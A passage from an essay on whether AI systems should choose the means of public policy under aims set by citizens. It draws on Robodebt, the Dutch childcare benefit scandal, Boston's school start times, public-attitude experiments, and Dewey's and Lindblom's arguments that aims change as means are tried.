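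In the meantime, Australia authorizes automated decisions one law at a time. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* counted 46 instances of primary legislation that allow them, only some with safeguards. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026 to carry out the two recommendations on automation. Her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards.

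A new law on disability support has renewed these concerns. Santow and Sacher (2026) called it "baffling" that the bill would allow automated decisions in such a sensitive area with so few safeguards. Weisenberger (2026) reports in *Robodebt encore?* that parliament passed the bill in August. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member and an early critic of averaging, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such failures.

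### Full recovery for small errors in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare benefit covers a large part of working parents' childcare costs, and parents have to pay the rest themselves. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance, based on the parents' estimates, and works out the correct amount later. Checking that parents had paid for childcare, and recovering money from those who hadn't, was a lawful aim.

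The means was an all-or-nothing rule. The tax authority treated parents who couldn't prove that they had paid their entire share as having no right to any benefit for that year. If a family's childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000, and the parents could prove that they had paid only €1,800 of their own €2,000, they had to repay the full €10,000. Under a proportional rule, they would have repaid only the benefit for the unproven €200, which is about €167.

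The tax authority also often refused affordable payment plans to parents it had classified as acting with intent or gross negligence, even when the evidence for this was weak. A family that had already spent the benefit on childcare could suddenly owe several months' income.

The all-or-nothing rule came from the tax authority's reading of Dutch law, not from an algorithm. The law stated that people owed the amount to be recovered "in full", and the tax authority took this to mean that it couldn't reduce a claim, however small the error behind it. The Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading for years, but on October 23, 2019, it ruled that the tax authority could weigh the consequences for a family before deciding how much to recover. It also ruled that parents who had paid part of their share could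 keep part of the benefit.

The Division had found room for leniency in a law that officials and judges had long treated as giving them no choice. In a 2021 review of its own conduct, it acknowledged that it had kept to the harsh reading for too long. Parents who appealed before 2019 had therefore faced human judges who could have helped them but believed the law didn't allow it.

Political pressure made things worse. In 2013, news that criminals had arranged for Bulgarians to claim Dutch benefits fraudulently caused an uproar, and politicians demanded a tougher approach to fraud. The tax authority began investigating childcare agencies it suspected of organizing fraud and sometimes stopped payments to all their customers. In a 2017 report, the National Ombudsman criticized the authority for treating 232 families linked to one agency with disproportionate harshness.

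### The risk model and the use of nationality

From 2013, the tax authority also used a model that scored applications by their risk of being wrong, and staff checked those with the highest scores. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that the model learned from past cases and that these staff received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

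A model can select people for checks without determining what happens to those who made a mistake. In an invented example, two groups each contain 10,000 families, and 5 percent of each have made the small error described above. The model selects 2 percent of the first group for checks and 6 percent of the second. If families with errors are no more likely than others to be selected, staff find 10 errors in the first group and 30 in the second. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the first group has to repay €100,000 and the second €300,000. With proportional recovery, they would owe about €1,700 and €5,000.

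The model caused the difference between the groups, though staff also treated people unequally by using nationality when looking for organized fraud. The recovery rule accounted for most of the size of the debts. Under that rule, small mistakes could have ruined families even if the model had ignored nationality. A fairer rule would have made the checks much less destructive, though still discriminatory.

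The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for processing applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. The decision covered the model, the search for organized fraud, and old records of dual nationality that the tax authority should have deleted. The tax authority had stopped using nationality as a risk indicator in October 2018.

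In April 2022 the tax authority received a second fine, of €3.7 million, over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters that contained more than 270,000 people, many of them without good reason. Staff had instructions to judge the risk of fraud partly by people's nationality and appearance. This discrimination came from people following instructions, and it could have happened with paper records.

### Two parliamentary reports and an unfinished compensation scheme

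*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary committee report published in December 2020, concluded that the treatment of parents had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority for assuming the worst of parents, ministers for being slow to act, parliament for passing laws that made too little allowance for hardship, and the administrative courts for failing to protect people.

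Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the scandal on January 15, 2021. An election was already due in March, and Rutte's party came first and led the next government. The cabinet acknowledged responsibility by resigning, but the election was a poor test of what voters thought about recovering childcare benefits, because they were also choosing a government to deal with the pandemic.

In February 2024, a second parliamentary committee published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), a report on two decades of fraud policy. It found that government, parliament and the courts had all lost sight of the people affected by their decisions, and warned that similar scandals could happen again.

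The state secretary responsible told parliament that nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases were complete before 2026 (1848.nl, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)*, 2026), but many parents are still waiting for additional compensation for what the scandal cost them. One foundation that handles these claims completes about 300 a month and needs to complete at least 675 for the government to meet its target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). In questions to the government, Moinat cites a newspaper report that parents wait 180 days before the foundation starts on their claims (*De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026).

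The government sent parliament a bill in October to clarify the steps and deadlines for families and municipalities, according to Enneking (2026), in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*. The government's obligations may also grow, because a court has ruled that the state is liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about this ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

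The compensation scheme may have asked parents for too little proof, after years in which the state demanded proof that many honest parents couldn't provide. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) cites an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose seven sources had worked closely on the assessments. They said the finance ministry had wrongly recognized at least 20,000 parents as victims, each of whom received €30,000 or more. Officials and politicians reportedly ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The ministry won't reclaim the money.

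### What a defender of the division of labor can reply

Neither scandal required advanced AI. Robodebt used simple division, and the Dutch model only helped select people who would be subject to a rule that officials and judges had already adopted. A means became an unlawful policy because an institution applied it to everyone and ignored the people who objected. This supports the critics' view that choosing means can amount to making policy, but it doesn't show that AI is especially likely to make policy this way.

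A defender can therefore reply that the fault lay with people. RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* quotes Nataliya Ilyushina, who argues that the machine did not fail in Robodebt and that people had misjudged what it could do. The official inquiries support this, since they mostly blamed ministers, departments, watchdogs and courts. Anyone who wants to keep officials in charge of means has to explain why officials would do better next time.

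The defender can also say that Robodebt violated the division of labor. Parliament had decided that benefits should depend on income in each fortnight, and officials secretly replaced that standard with another. An AI system that faithfully applied the Social Security Act would not have treated an average as proof of a debt. This reply is fair, but it does little to show that AI's superior knowledge would have helped, because the departments already had the correct legal answer in 2014. Officials could have set aside the same answer from an AI system, as they did the lawyers' advice. The system would have helped only if officials could not easily overrule it or hide its answer.

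Morrison's conduct is also a problem for the reply, because he set a direction and left delivery to officials, roughly as politicians are supposed to do under this division of labor. The scheme went wrong partly because he didn't examine the means when he had reason to. A defender can accept this and require whoever sets the aims to examine how the system pursues them, but politicians would then need enough time and knowledge to do so.

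The Dutch case is harder for the defender because for years the tax authority was applying the law as the highest administrative court understood it. An AI system built in 2015 to follow the law faithfully would have demanded the whole €10,000 from the family with €200 of unproven costs, and more consistently than any official. It might also have calculated in advance how many families would owe thousands of euros for errors worth a few hundred, and how few of them could pay. If somebody had asked for that calculation and sent Parliament the results, Parliament could have changed the law.

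## Why citizens care about means as well as aims

Robodebt and the Dutch recovery rule had terrible results, so people could object to them without caring about means for their own sake. But people sometimes object to a means that would achieve exactly what they wanted. An AI system won't account for such objections unless its aim or constraints include them.

### Objections that remain when the outcome is the same

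Suppose a benefits agency can find the same wrong claims at the same cost either by asking claimants for their bank statements or by secretly copying the statements from their banks. Someone who wants fewer wrong payments can still object that secret copying violates a right to privacy. The Dutch welfare fraud system SyRI linked personal data from several sources, and Mökander and Schroeder note that this breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Linking the data would have breached the Convention even if everyone SyRI flagged had been guilty.

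The choice of means can also determine who bears the burdens. An agency could check 10,000 claimants once each, or check 1,000 people with irregular earnings ten times each. Similarly, wind turbines in two places can supply the same electricity but have different neighbors. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) cites research in which half of Germans accepted onshore wind farms in general, but only 35 percent accepted one within 500 meters of their homes.

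Other objections concern how a government treats people. An agency that needs a missing payslip can write that its records don't match, or it can open its letter with a warning about prison sentences for fraud. Even if both letters brought in the same payslips, the second would express distrust of honest people. An agency might also end a claim correctly but without letting the claimant reply. The claimant has been denied a hearing, even though nothing they could have said would have changed the decision.

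Finally, people may value doing something themselves. A town's residents might meet every year to divide a small budget between parks and playgrounds. A model that accurately predicted their preferences might choose the same projects in a second and save everyone an evening. Some residents would be glad, but others would miss deciding together.

### Boston's school start times

Boston's attempt to change its school hours in 2017 provoked several of these objections. According to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), 73 percent of secondary students started at or before 8 a.m., which pediatricians considered too early for teenagers. A third of elementary students finished at 4:10 p.m., and parents disliked having young children walk home in the dark. The 125 schools couldn't all start at 8:30 without a huge increase in costs, because each bus served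 several schools.

A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built an optimizer for the problem, aiming for later high school starts, lower costs and a fairer distribution of start times. In The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), the law professor Ellen Goodman explains that it took about 30 minutes to sort through the options, which numbered 1 followed by 120 zeros. The new schedule did very well on these measures. The share of secondary students starting after 8 a.m. would rise from 27 to over 94 percent, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4 p.m. would fall from 33 to 15 percent. About 54 percent of students in each major racial and ethnic group would get the popular slot between 8 and 9 a.m., which only 39 percent of white students had before.

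After the school committee approved the policy on December 6, families learned that start times would change at 84 percent of schools, and by two hours or more at 17 elementary schools. Some children would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30. Their parents would need more after-school care, and one local program already charged over $700 a month for two children. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, pointed out that parents of color were more likely to have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours. The hardship would therefore be unequal even though every group got an equal share of good start times.

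Parents also complained about how the district had treated them. The city had reached about 10,000 people through 17 meetings and other outreach, but the Bay State Banner's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students* objects that the city had asked parents about later high school starts without asking about earlier elementary ones. In the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS Parent*, a parent adds that the council representing parents of children with special needs heard about the policy only two days before the announcement. Protesters carried signs reading "Families over algorithms" and "Students are not widgets", and nearly 9,000 people signed a petition.

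On December 22, Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the schedule. In a letter that appears in WHDH's *Boston Public Schools announce they will not change school start times*, he maintained that the schedule would have achieved its goal but admitted that it disrupted families more than the district had intended. The district kept the team's more efficient bus routes but gave up as much as $15 million a year in further savings.

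Joichi Ito, an MIT professor, thought people would have agreed that the schedule was better on the whole if they had understood what it was optimizing. Goodman suggests that many families might have rejected it however well the city explained it, and that the team could have run the optimizer again with more emphasis on stability, though the result would have been somewhat less equitable. Goodman's explanation fits the protests better, since parents didn't need to understand the optimizer to know what a 7:15 start would do to their mornings. But it also makes Boston weaker evidence that people care about means for their own sake, because much of the anger was about disruption, an outcome the optimizer had given too little weight. The complaint that nobody had asked parents about earlier elementary starts is better evidence, because a less disruptive schedule would not have resolved it.

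### A tax system that experiments on taxpayers

Mökander and Schroeder imagine a tax system and assume broad agreement that the government should reduce economic inequality, so the aim is not in dispute. Policymakers write a formula based on measures of income and wealth, decide which taxes, exemptions and credits the system may change, and give it detailed data on how people respond. The system then tries different taxes, observes what people do, and keeps adjusting. The AI Economist experimented in a simulation, but this system would experiment on the real population. Mökander and Schroeder raise three objections that apply even if the system works as intended.

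One concern is that the system would pursue equality and ignore other political values, such as individual freedom. This is mainly a fault in the aim, so a defender of the division of labor can ask citizens for a more complete one. But Mökander and Schroeder don't believe any formula would end the conflict between freedom and equality, because they think the two can't be fully reconciled.

Another objection is that the system would override citizens' sense of obligation to one another. Many people regard taxes as their contribution to society, but the system would study taxpayers to find out how to extract the most money from them. They might pay the same amount as before, but paying would mean something different to them. Mökander and Schroeder's comparison of Sweden and the United States partly answers this objection. People tend to be more willing to obey laws that are clear and consistently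 applied, so automation could strengthen their sense of obligation by removing arbitrary exemptions. A system that continually changed the rules would lose that advantage.

The third objection is that people would stop seeing themselves as self-determining, because the system would use what it learned about them to shape their attitudes and preferences. This is the most serious objection for the division of labor, which requires aims to come from outside the AI. If the system makes people want what it is already doing, their later votes no longer control it as the proposal intends. A legislature could forbid the system from deliberately influencing opinion, but any tax that changes how people live may also change what they want.

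Because such a system makes aims explicit, people who can't follow its calculations can still argue about whether they want equal incomes or equal opportunities. Mökander and Schroeder add that consistent enforcement might teach people about their laws. Chance and official discretion now soften many rules, and people might find they dislike those rules once a machine applies them every time.

### Alienation from a world one did not make

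In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman asks what would be wrong with government by AI if its results were excellent. Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", a system that has studied everything people have digitized and governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good. Anyone who values democracy only for its results would have to prefer an algocrat with better results. People who value democracy because it treats citizens as equals might have no objection either, since a machine doesn't live among them as a privileged superior. This second argument seems too quick, because the people who build and maintain the machine do live among other citizens and could have far more power than anyone else.

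Another argument for democracy is that having a voice lets people see their social world as something they have made. They might feel alienated under an algocrat even if it always served their interests. Lechterman is unsure how much this matters, because many people might accept some alienation in exchange for much less injustice.

The argument is weaker against the division of labor, because citizens who chose the aims could recognize them in the results. But this depends on how much their choices determined. If a legislature asked designers only to reduce wrong payments without burdening honest claimants, and left the rest to them, a claimant facing a third check in one year would see little in that check that citizens had chosen.

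### Experiments on who decides

Survey results on public attitudes toward AI in government vary widely. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey in which 51 percent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. But in a German survey that Lünich and colleagues cite, only about 15 percent favored using AI in political decisions. Experiments can be more informative, because researchers can keep the outcome the same and change who decides.

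Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, ran an experiment on the European Union's annual budget. In April 2019, they showed 572 people the same pie chart of spending. One group read that politicians had made the decision, another that an algorithm had made it alone, and another that politicians had adopted an algorithm's suggestions. On five-point scales, the algorithm alone scored about 0.5 points lower than politicians alone on whether citizens could influence the decision, and about 0.35 points lower on both the fairness of the process and acceptance of the decision. Politicians who adopted an algorithm's suggestions scored 0.26 points lower than politicians alone on citizens' influence but about the same on everything else.

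The budget was identical, so disagreement with the spending can't explain the differences. But participants thought the algorithm slightly less likely than politicians to achieve the EU's goals, with average ratings of 3.15 and 3.37. Some may therefore have objected to the results they expected. Dividing money between policy areas is also largely a choice of aims, which the division of labor leaves to citizens.

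Lünich and colleagues came closer to testing a choice of means. In 2022, they asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. Some read that an AI system proposed the sites using technical data and information about local acceptance, while others read that a citizens' council proposed them. In both versions, a regional authority made the final decision. Participants thought citizens had slightly more influence with the council, but the researchers detected no difference in perceived fairness, expected results or acceptance of the decision. This is some evidence that people don't much mind AI proposing means if officials remain in charge. It is weaker evidence about the value of taking part, because participants only read about a council.

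Other research suggests that people are warier of giving AI discretion. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026) found that people in Britain and Japan were fairly open to AI in routine administration but less supportive when decisions were complex or discretionary. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, in *Democracy by Algorithm*, found that people in both countries preferred AI that helps members of parliament over AI that decides in their place. The division of labor keeps elected politicians but gives AI many of the discretionary decisions that people are reluctant to hand over.

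People can also approve of what AI achieves and still feel that they are losing control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,198 people in Britain descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. When the text described the benefits of AI, trust in government was higher than when it described human officials (3.71 compared with 3.21). But the feeling of losing control also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale. Some versions added a warning that the government would become dependent on AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that its reasoning was opaque. With any of these warnings, the feeling of losing control rose to about 5.4, and trust fell below its level for human officials. An agency that kept a working appeals process and enough trained staff could avoid some of the problems described in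 the warnings.

Studies of procedural fairness have reached different conclusions about whether people consider algorithms fairer than officials, and Lünich and colleagues conclude that the answer probably depends on the context. But a good process, even one that involves AI, can make an unwelcome decision easier to accept. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which an AI interviewed people about policies such as a higher minimum wage. A display then let participants hear about the experiences behind other people's views. All 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who used the display considered the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more.

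Attitudes may also change as people learn more. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports an experiment that gave more than 1,500 workers either a human manager or an "AI boss". Weeks later, the type of manager had made little difference to their views on AI in government decisions, but factual information about AI had changed those views significantly. Even stable attitudes can't show whether an objection is justified, since a majority might be content with a fraud check that violates a minority's privacy.

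### Including procedural values among the aims

Christiano can accept most of these objections without giving up the division of labor, because he lets citizens choose procedural values as well as results. If they want a hearing before payments stop, that becomes part of the aim. But the aim could then become as detailed as the policy it was meant to replace. Citizens might have to specify which records the agency may open, how it should word its letters, how long claimants have to reply, and what happens if they are in the hospital.

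General constraints can avoid much of this detail. Michelle Wu, then president of Boston's city council, proposed that no school's start time should change by more than an hour from one year to the next. This rule excludes a huge number of schedules without choosing any of them, and parents can easily check whether the district has followed it. A rule that nobody loses a payment without having two weeks to reply would cover checks by letter, phone and interview, and any method invented later.

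Such constraints have drawbacks. Under Wu's rule, moving a school's start time from 9:30 to 7:15 would take three years, and the schedules in between might need more buses. An optimizer can estimate these drawbacks, so citizens can decide whether the constraint is worth keeping. But citizens have to think of the constraint first, and many Boston parents discovered how much they cared about stability only when they saw the new schedule.

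Two members of the Boston team later tried to solve this problem in San Francisco. UVA Darden's *Optimization for School Schedules* explains that they used a simpler estimate of bus costs, which let them produce a schedule in tens of seconds. Officials could tick constraints in a spreadsheet and see the best options that met them. In 2021, the district adopted new times for its 133 schools, saving nearly $5.5 million a year. A Georgia Tech analysis of a later survey found that satisfaction averaged 3.26 out of 5 overall, 2.98 among African American respondents and 3.41 among Asian respondents.

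San Francisco also had advantages that Boston lacked. A state law required later start times, and the schools were teaching online when the district planned the change. San Francisco's success therefore doesn't show that the new tool would have saved Boston's plan. The city also departed from a strict division of labor, because officials worked out what they wanted by comparing means and then chose one themselves.

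General constraints work less well against contempt and distrust. An instruction to treat claimants with respect applies to every letter, but the writer must still decide whether mentioning prosecution is disrespectful. A ban on mentioning prosecution is easier to enforce but doesn't prevent other insults.

Activities that people value doing themselves are harder still to accommodate. Citizens can keep particular decisions for themselves, such as the town's parks budget, and let AI choose the means elsewhere. But some may want to help choose means in general, and no constraint on the AI's choice can give them that. Christiano's theory would let citizens adopt this participation as a procedural value, but wherever they did, AI could no longer choose the means on its own.

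## The pragmatist objection that aims change as means are tried

Pragmatism is a school of philosophy that tests ideas by acting on them. John Dewey, one of its leading figures, thought people learn much of what they value when they see what a particular plan involves, as Boston's parents did. If he was right, citizens can't always finish choosing their aims before somebody starts trying out means.

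### Dewey's ends-in-view

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey called an aim that guides action an "end-in-view". He treated it as a working proposal, much like a scientific hypothesis. Anyone who adopts one predicts that a whole course of action, including what people must give up for it and what else it causes, will prove worthwhile, and they test that prediction by acting on it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates this with a person walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to bridge it is narrow at one end, the walker has poor balance, and a hungry-looking bear is on the other side. It would be irrational for the walker to settle on reaching the lake before finding out what it takes to get there and what happens on arrival.

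Dewey used a story by the essayist Charles Lamb to ridicule the idea that an end can be valued apart from its means. A house burns down with pigs inside, and the owners discover that roast pork is delicious. From then on they build houses, shut pigs in them and burn them down. Dewey argued that there would be nothing absurd about this if an end had the same value whatever the means.

Weights can change too. A man who usually wants a cheap, durable suit may need a suit for job interviews. Style now matters more, because it could help him get a better-paid job, and durability may matter less if he will wear the suit only once. His usual weights no longer fit, so he has to work out new ones while comparing suits. An objective function, by contrast, contains weights that somebody chose before the system compared any options.

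### An aim that changes twice

Fixed-aim delegation means handing over the choice of means under an aim that stays unchanged while the agent works. Dewey's view leads to an objection with four premises:

1. People can't tell how much an aim is worth to them until they know what pursuing it costs and causes.
2. They learn some of this only by trying particular means.
3. What they learn can give them good reason to change the aim, including its weights.
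4. Under fixed-aim delegation, the agent keeps pursuing the original aim whatever they learn.

So an AI system could serve its stated aim perfectly while doing something citizens no longer have reason to want. Brennan worried that voters lack information about trade-offs, but experts could in principle give them that information before they vote. Under the second premise, sometimes nobody has the information yet.

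Suppose a legislature tells its benefits agency to reduce overpayments while checking as few honest claimants as possible. The agency's AI system finds that it can drop most checks if it texts every claimant a warning about the penalties for not reporting earnings. Overpayments fall by $8 million a year. Then food banks notice new visitors whose benefits have stopped. A survey finds that 1,500 eligible people gave up their claims because they were afraid of making a mistake. They are losing an average of $4,000 a year each, or $6 million altogether. The legislature hadn't mentioned them because nobody expected a text message to drive them away. After a public debate, it restates the aim as paying everyone the right amount, with a dollar wrongly withheld counting as heavily as a dollar wrongly paid. By this measure, the texts have gained only $2 million a year.

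In the second round, the system stops the warnings and collects payroll data from employers every week, so it can correct payments without claimants reporting anything. Overpayments are now $7 million below their original level, and eligible people no longer drop out. But agency staff can also see in the data where claimants work and on which days. A woman learns that her violent former husband, who works for the agency, has looked up her shifts. Many people who supported the new aim had never considered this risk. The legislature lets the system receive each claimant's total earnings but not the employer's name or the hours worked, although this adds $1 million to overpayments. The aim now includes a judgment that this much privacy is worth at least $1 million a year.

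The example supports the claim that people learn their aims by acting. Dewey sometimes seems to make the stronger claim that no aim exists apart from the means to it. That would rule out any division of labor, because citizens would have no aim to hand over until somebody had chosen the means. But the legislature could compare text messages with payroll data only because it wanted something that both might provide. A walker who turns back at the ditch may still want to reach the lake and look for another path. Dewey's stronger claim seems to confuse an aim with the plan for achieving it. He also conceded that deliberation has to take some values for granted, such as the walker's wish to avoid injury, even if people question those values at other times.

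The objection does not depend on whether citizens changed their minds about people who drop out or had always cared about them and never thought to say so. Either way, the system was pursuing an aim that they rejected once they saw the results.

### Lindblom on choosing values and policies together

The political economist Charles Lindblom thought that administrators work much as Dewey described. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an administrator making policy on inflation. A fully systematic administrator would list every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and calculate how much of each is worth giving up for more of another. The administrator would then compare all possible policies, from abolishing markets to abolishing public controls. A more realistic administrator would aim to keep prices level,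 perhaps with a few other goals in mind, and disregard most other values for the moment.

A table in the essay, which the University of Utah's *Muddling Through* reproduces, describes the choice of goals and the analysis of actions as "closely intertwined". Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, gives the example of analysts who can't say how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment until they have particular policies in front of them. He compares them to a car buyer, who doesn't first decide how much speed is worth in terms of status and then look for a car to match, and who may not think about beauty until the cars are in view. On this account, a government may leave the weight on lost output out of its central bank's instructions because it doesn't know what the weight should be, rather than to avoid a hard question.

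Lindblom gives two reasons why the systematic method fails, and AI affects them differently. One is that no person or committee can gather and compare all the relevant information. In *Incrementalism*, Bendor judges that Lindblom's criticism has held up well, including the part based on people's cognitive limits. But an AI system can compare far more policies than an administrator can, so this part has less force against AI. The other reason is that people disagree about values and are unsure of their own, and a legislature can't find out what it wants by using more computing power.

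People can also agree on a policy without agreeing on its aim. Lindblom points out that legislators may support the same sales tax for different reasons, and that one person's means can be another's end. A coalition might vote to phone claimants before checking them because half its members want to save staff time and the other half want to spare claimants worry. If an AI system first needed weights for these two goals, the coalition would have to settle a disagreement it could otherwise leave alone. The division of labor thus demands more agreement than democratic government usually needs. A defender can reply that the disagreement will return when the two goals conflict, and that officials will then settle it if the legislature hasn't.

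### Richardson and Habermas on experts and politics

In *Democratic Autonomy* (2002), the philosopher Henry Richardson argues that agencies have to reason about ends as well as means, because statutes leave ends vague or in conflict. He therefore rejects the view that legislatures set ends while agencies merely find the means. One way to reason about an end is to specify it, which means restating it in more detail. For example, "Don't burden honest claimants" might become "don't stop anyone's payments until they have had two weeks to reply".

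Richardson thinks that people can reason about conflicting ends in this way without measuring them on a common scale. If so, a legislature doesn't always need to assign weights to savings and hardship to settle a conflict between them. But unelected officials who specified ends alone would have arbitrary power over citizens, so Richardson wants agencies to reason in public and let the people affected take part. A language model could draft many possible specifications, but on this view it could not adopt one on the public's behalf.

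In his 1960s essay *The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described three models of how experts and politicians work together. In the decisionist model, which he associated with Weber, politicians choose values by an act of will that reasoning can't fully justify, and experts supply the means. In the technocratic model, politicians carry out what experts present as technically necessary and have little left to decide. In the pragmatist model, which he took from Dewey, experts and politicians question each other. A society's values guide which techniques it develops, and people reconsider those values in light of what the techniques make possible.

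Habermas held that only the pragmatist model is necessarily connected to democracy. In the decisionist model, the public does little more than choose leaders. Like that model, the proposal for AI separates values from means, although Christiano's version asks citizens to deliberate about values. The proposal can also become technocratic unintentionally if a legislature leaves out the weights and accepts whatever the designers supply. The pragmatist model avoids both problems but needs a public that is able and willing to take part, and Habermas doubted that the mass democracies of his time had one.

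### How democratic learning differs from optimization

The political scientists Pascal König and Georg Wenzelburger argue that democratic learning differs in kind from an optimizer's, because democratic politics has to find out what the criterion should be, while an optimizer gets better at meeting one that somebody has already chosen. No data set contains the right answers on abortion or same-sex marriage. People also reinterpret their values, as many societies have done with gender roles over the past century, and then see problems where they saw none before.

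In the benefits example, the system could learn from its score that text messages reduce overpayments, but not that people who drop out matter, because the score gave them no weight. König and Wenzelburger are right about optimizers of this kind. Their claim is less convincing for language models, which can join an argument about what the aim should be and might well suggest counting those people. But a good suggestion doesn't change a public aim until citizens or their representatives adopt it. Citizens and language models then differ more in their authority to revise the aim than in their ability to think of the revision.

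König and Wenzelburger would keep algorithms out of setting goals but let them help choose policy instruments once democratic procedures have set the goals. But they admit that choosing instruments can itself be political and that somebody still has to decide exactly what a system should optimize.

### The stated objective as an incomplete contract

A legislature is unlikely to write an aim so carefully that it never needs restating. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield explained why in 2018 by comparing an AI system's stated objective to an incomplete contract. No employment contract covers everything an employee should do, because nobody can foresee every situation. Contracts work anyway because law and custom supply implied terms. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract never mentions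 vases, but a robot rewarded only for delivering boxes has no reason to avoid it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that researchers should build systems that can fill gaps as people do, by drawing on the norms around them. Language models have made this much easier because they learn a lot about ordinary norms from text. A current model running a benefits program wouldn't need an explicit rule against phoning claimants at three in the morning.

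But an implied term fills a gap with something the parties already accept or would have accepted if they had thought of it. The payroll data raised a question on which people had no settled view, and knowledge of existing norms might not have answered it. When a contract no longer suits the situation, the parties can renegotiate. For a public program, renegotiating means going back to the legislature, and somebody must first notice a reason to go back.

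### Who notices the side effects

Lindblom thought that the people who plan a program don't have to notice all its side effects themselves. In his example, a president expands highway building to help national defense, relieve congestion and develop the economy. The planners ignore toll roads' profits, the destruction of homes and many other consequences. Toll-road authorities raise their concerns in Congress. Years later, church leaders notice that people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to bring them back to church, perhaps without connecting the problem to the highways. Lindblom argued that policies taken together can still be rational if other decision-makers attend to the values that the planners neglected.

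This process favors people with organizations to speak for them. Toll-road authorities can send representatives to Congress, but people who have quietly given up their benefits usually can't. Caseworkers can partly make up for this, because they hear about problems that no form records. If AI answers the calls and reads the letters, fewer employees will hear about such problems.

AI might detect some side effects sooner than caseworkers would. A system could spot a fall in claims within days and compare its timing with the date of the text messages. But a fall in claims can look like success to an agency trying to reduce overpayments, and the agency's records don't include the line at the food bank. An agency could have a second system search for harms that the first one's objective leaves out, and pay claimants' groups to interview people who have stopped claiming. The agency would also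 need to act on the findings. The Australian government kept averaging for almost three years after newspapers reported plainly wrong Robodebts.

### Reviewing aims, asking questions and mapping routes

A defender of the division of labor can accept most of the objection and drop only the requirement that aims stay fixed for long. Canada's government and central bank, for example, review their agreement on the inflation target every five years. Regular reviews fit Christiano's observation that citizens rethink their aims after seeing results. But harm can build up between reviews. The people who gave up their benefits were losing $500,000 a month. A sudden fall in claims could trigger an earlier review, but only if somebody had thought to watch for it.

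An AI system can also ask when it is unsure. Suppose that in the original benefits example it considers weights of $50 and $150 per honest claimant checked equally likely. The low threshold scores $1.6 million at the first weight and $800,000 at the second, so its expected score is $1.2 million. The high threshold's expected score is $1.14 million, so without asking, the system would choose the low one. If it asks first, it can choose the low threshold when the weight is $50 and the high one, which scores $1.01 million, when the weight is $150. That raises the expected score to $1.305 million. The answer is therefore worth $105,000, and the system should ask unless getting an answer costs more than that.

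This works only for uncertainty that the system represents. If its designers had entered $50 as a fixed figure, the same calculation would give the question no value, even if the legislature would have answered $150. The system also would not ask how to weigh a side effect that neither it nor its designers had considered.

Another reply is that experts should chart several policy routes instead of recommending the best policy for a fixed target. Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch developed this approach in *Cartography of Pathways* (2015) for climate assessments, which summarize research for governments. They compare experts to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. Experts should describe each route's goals, means, costs and side effects, and state the value judgments behind it. People can then reconsider the target itself. They might support a strict limit on global warming until they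 learn that one route to it would take a great deal of land from food crops, then support it again if another route would not. After a government has tried a route, experts examine what happened and revise the map.

AI is well suited to this work because it can chart many routes quickly, as the optimizer for San Francisco's schools did with possible schedules. But citizens or their representatives would then choose aims and means together, and AI would only advise on means. Mapmakers also influence the decision by leaving routes out, and no map can show an effect that nobody expected. A map for the benefits agency would probably have included the privacy risk of using payroll data, a familiar problem, but it could easily have missed that a text message would frighten people.

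### Aims stable enough to delegate

König and Wenzelburger think algorithms work best where objectives are fairly clear and stable and similar decisions come up often enough to learn from. Some Danish municipalities, for example, predict where elderly people will need help. How soon side effects appear and whether the agency can undo them also matter. If an AI system times traffic lights badly, drivers lose some time until the city resets them, but a family that has given up its benefits could lose its home before anyone restates the aim.

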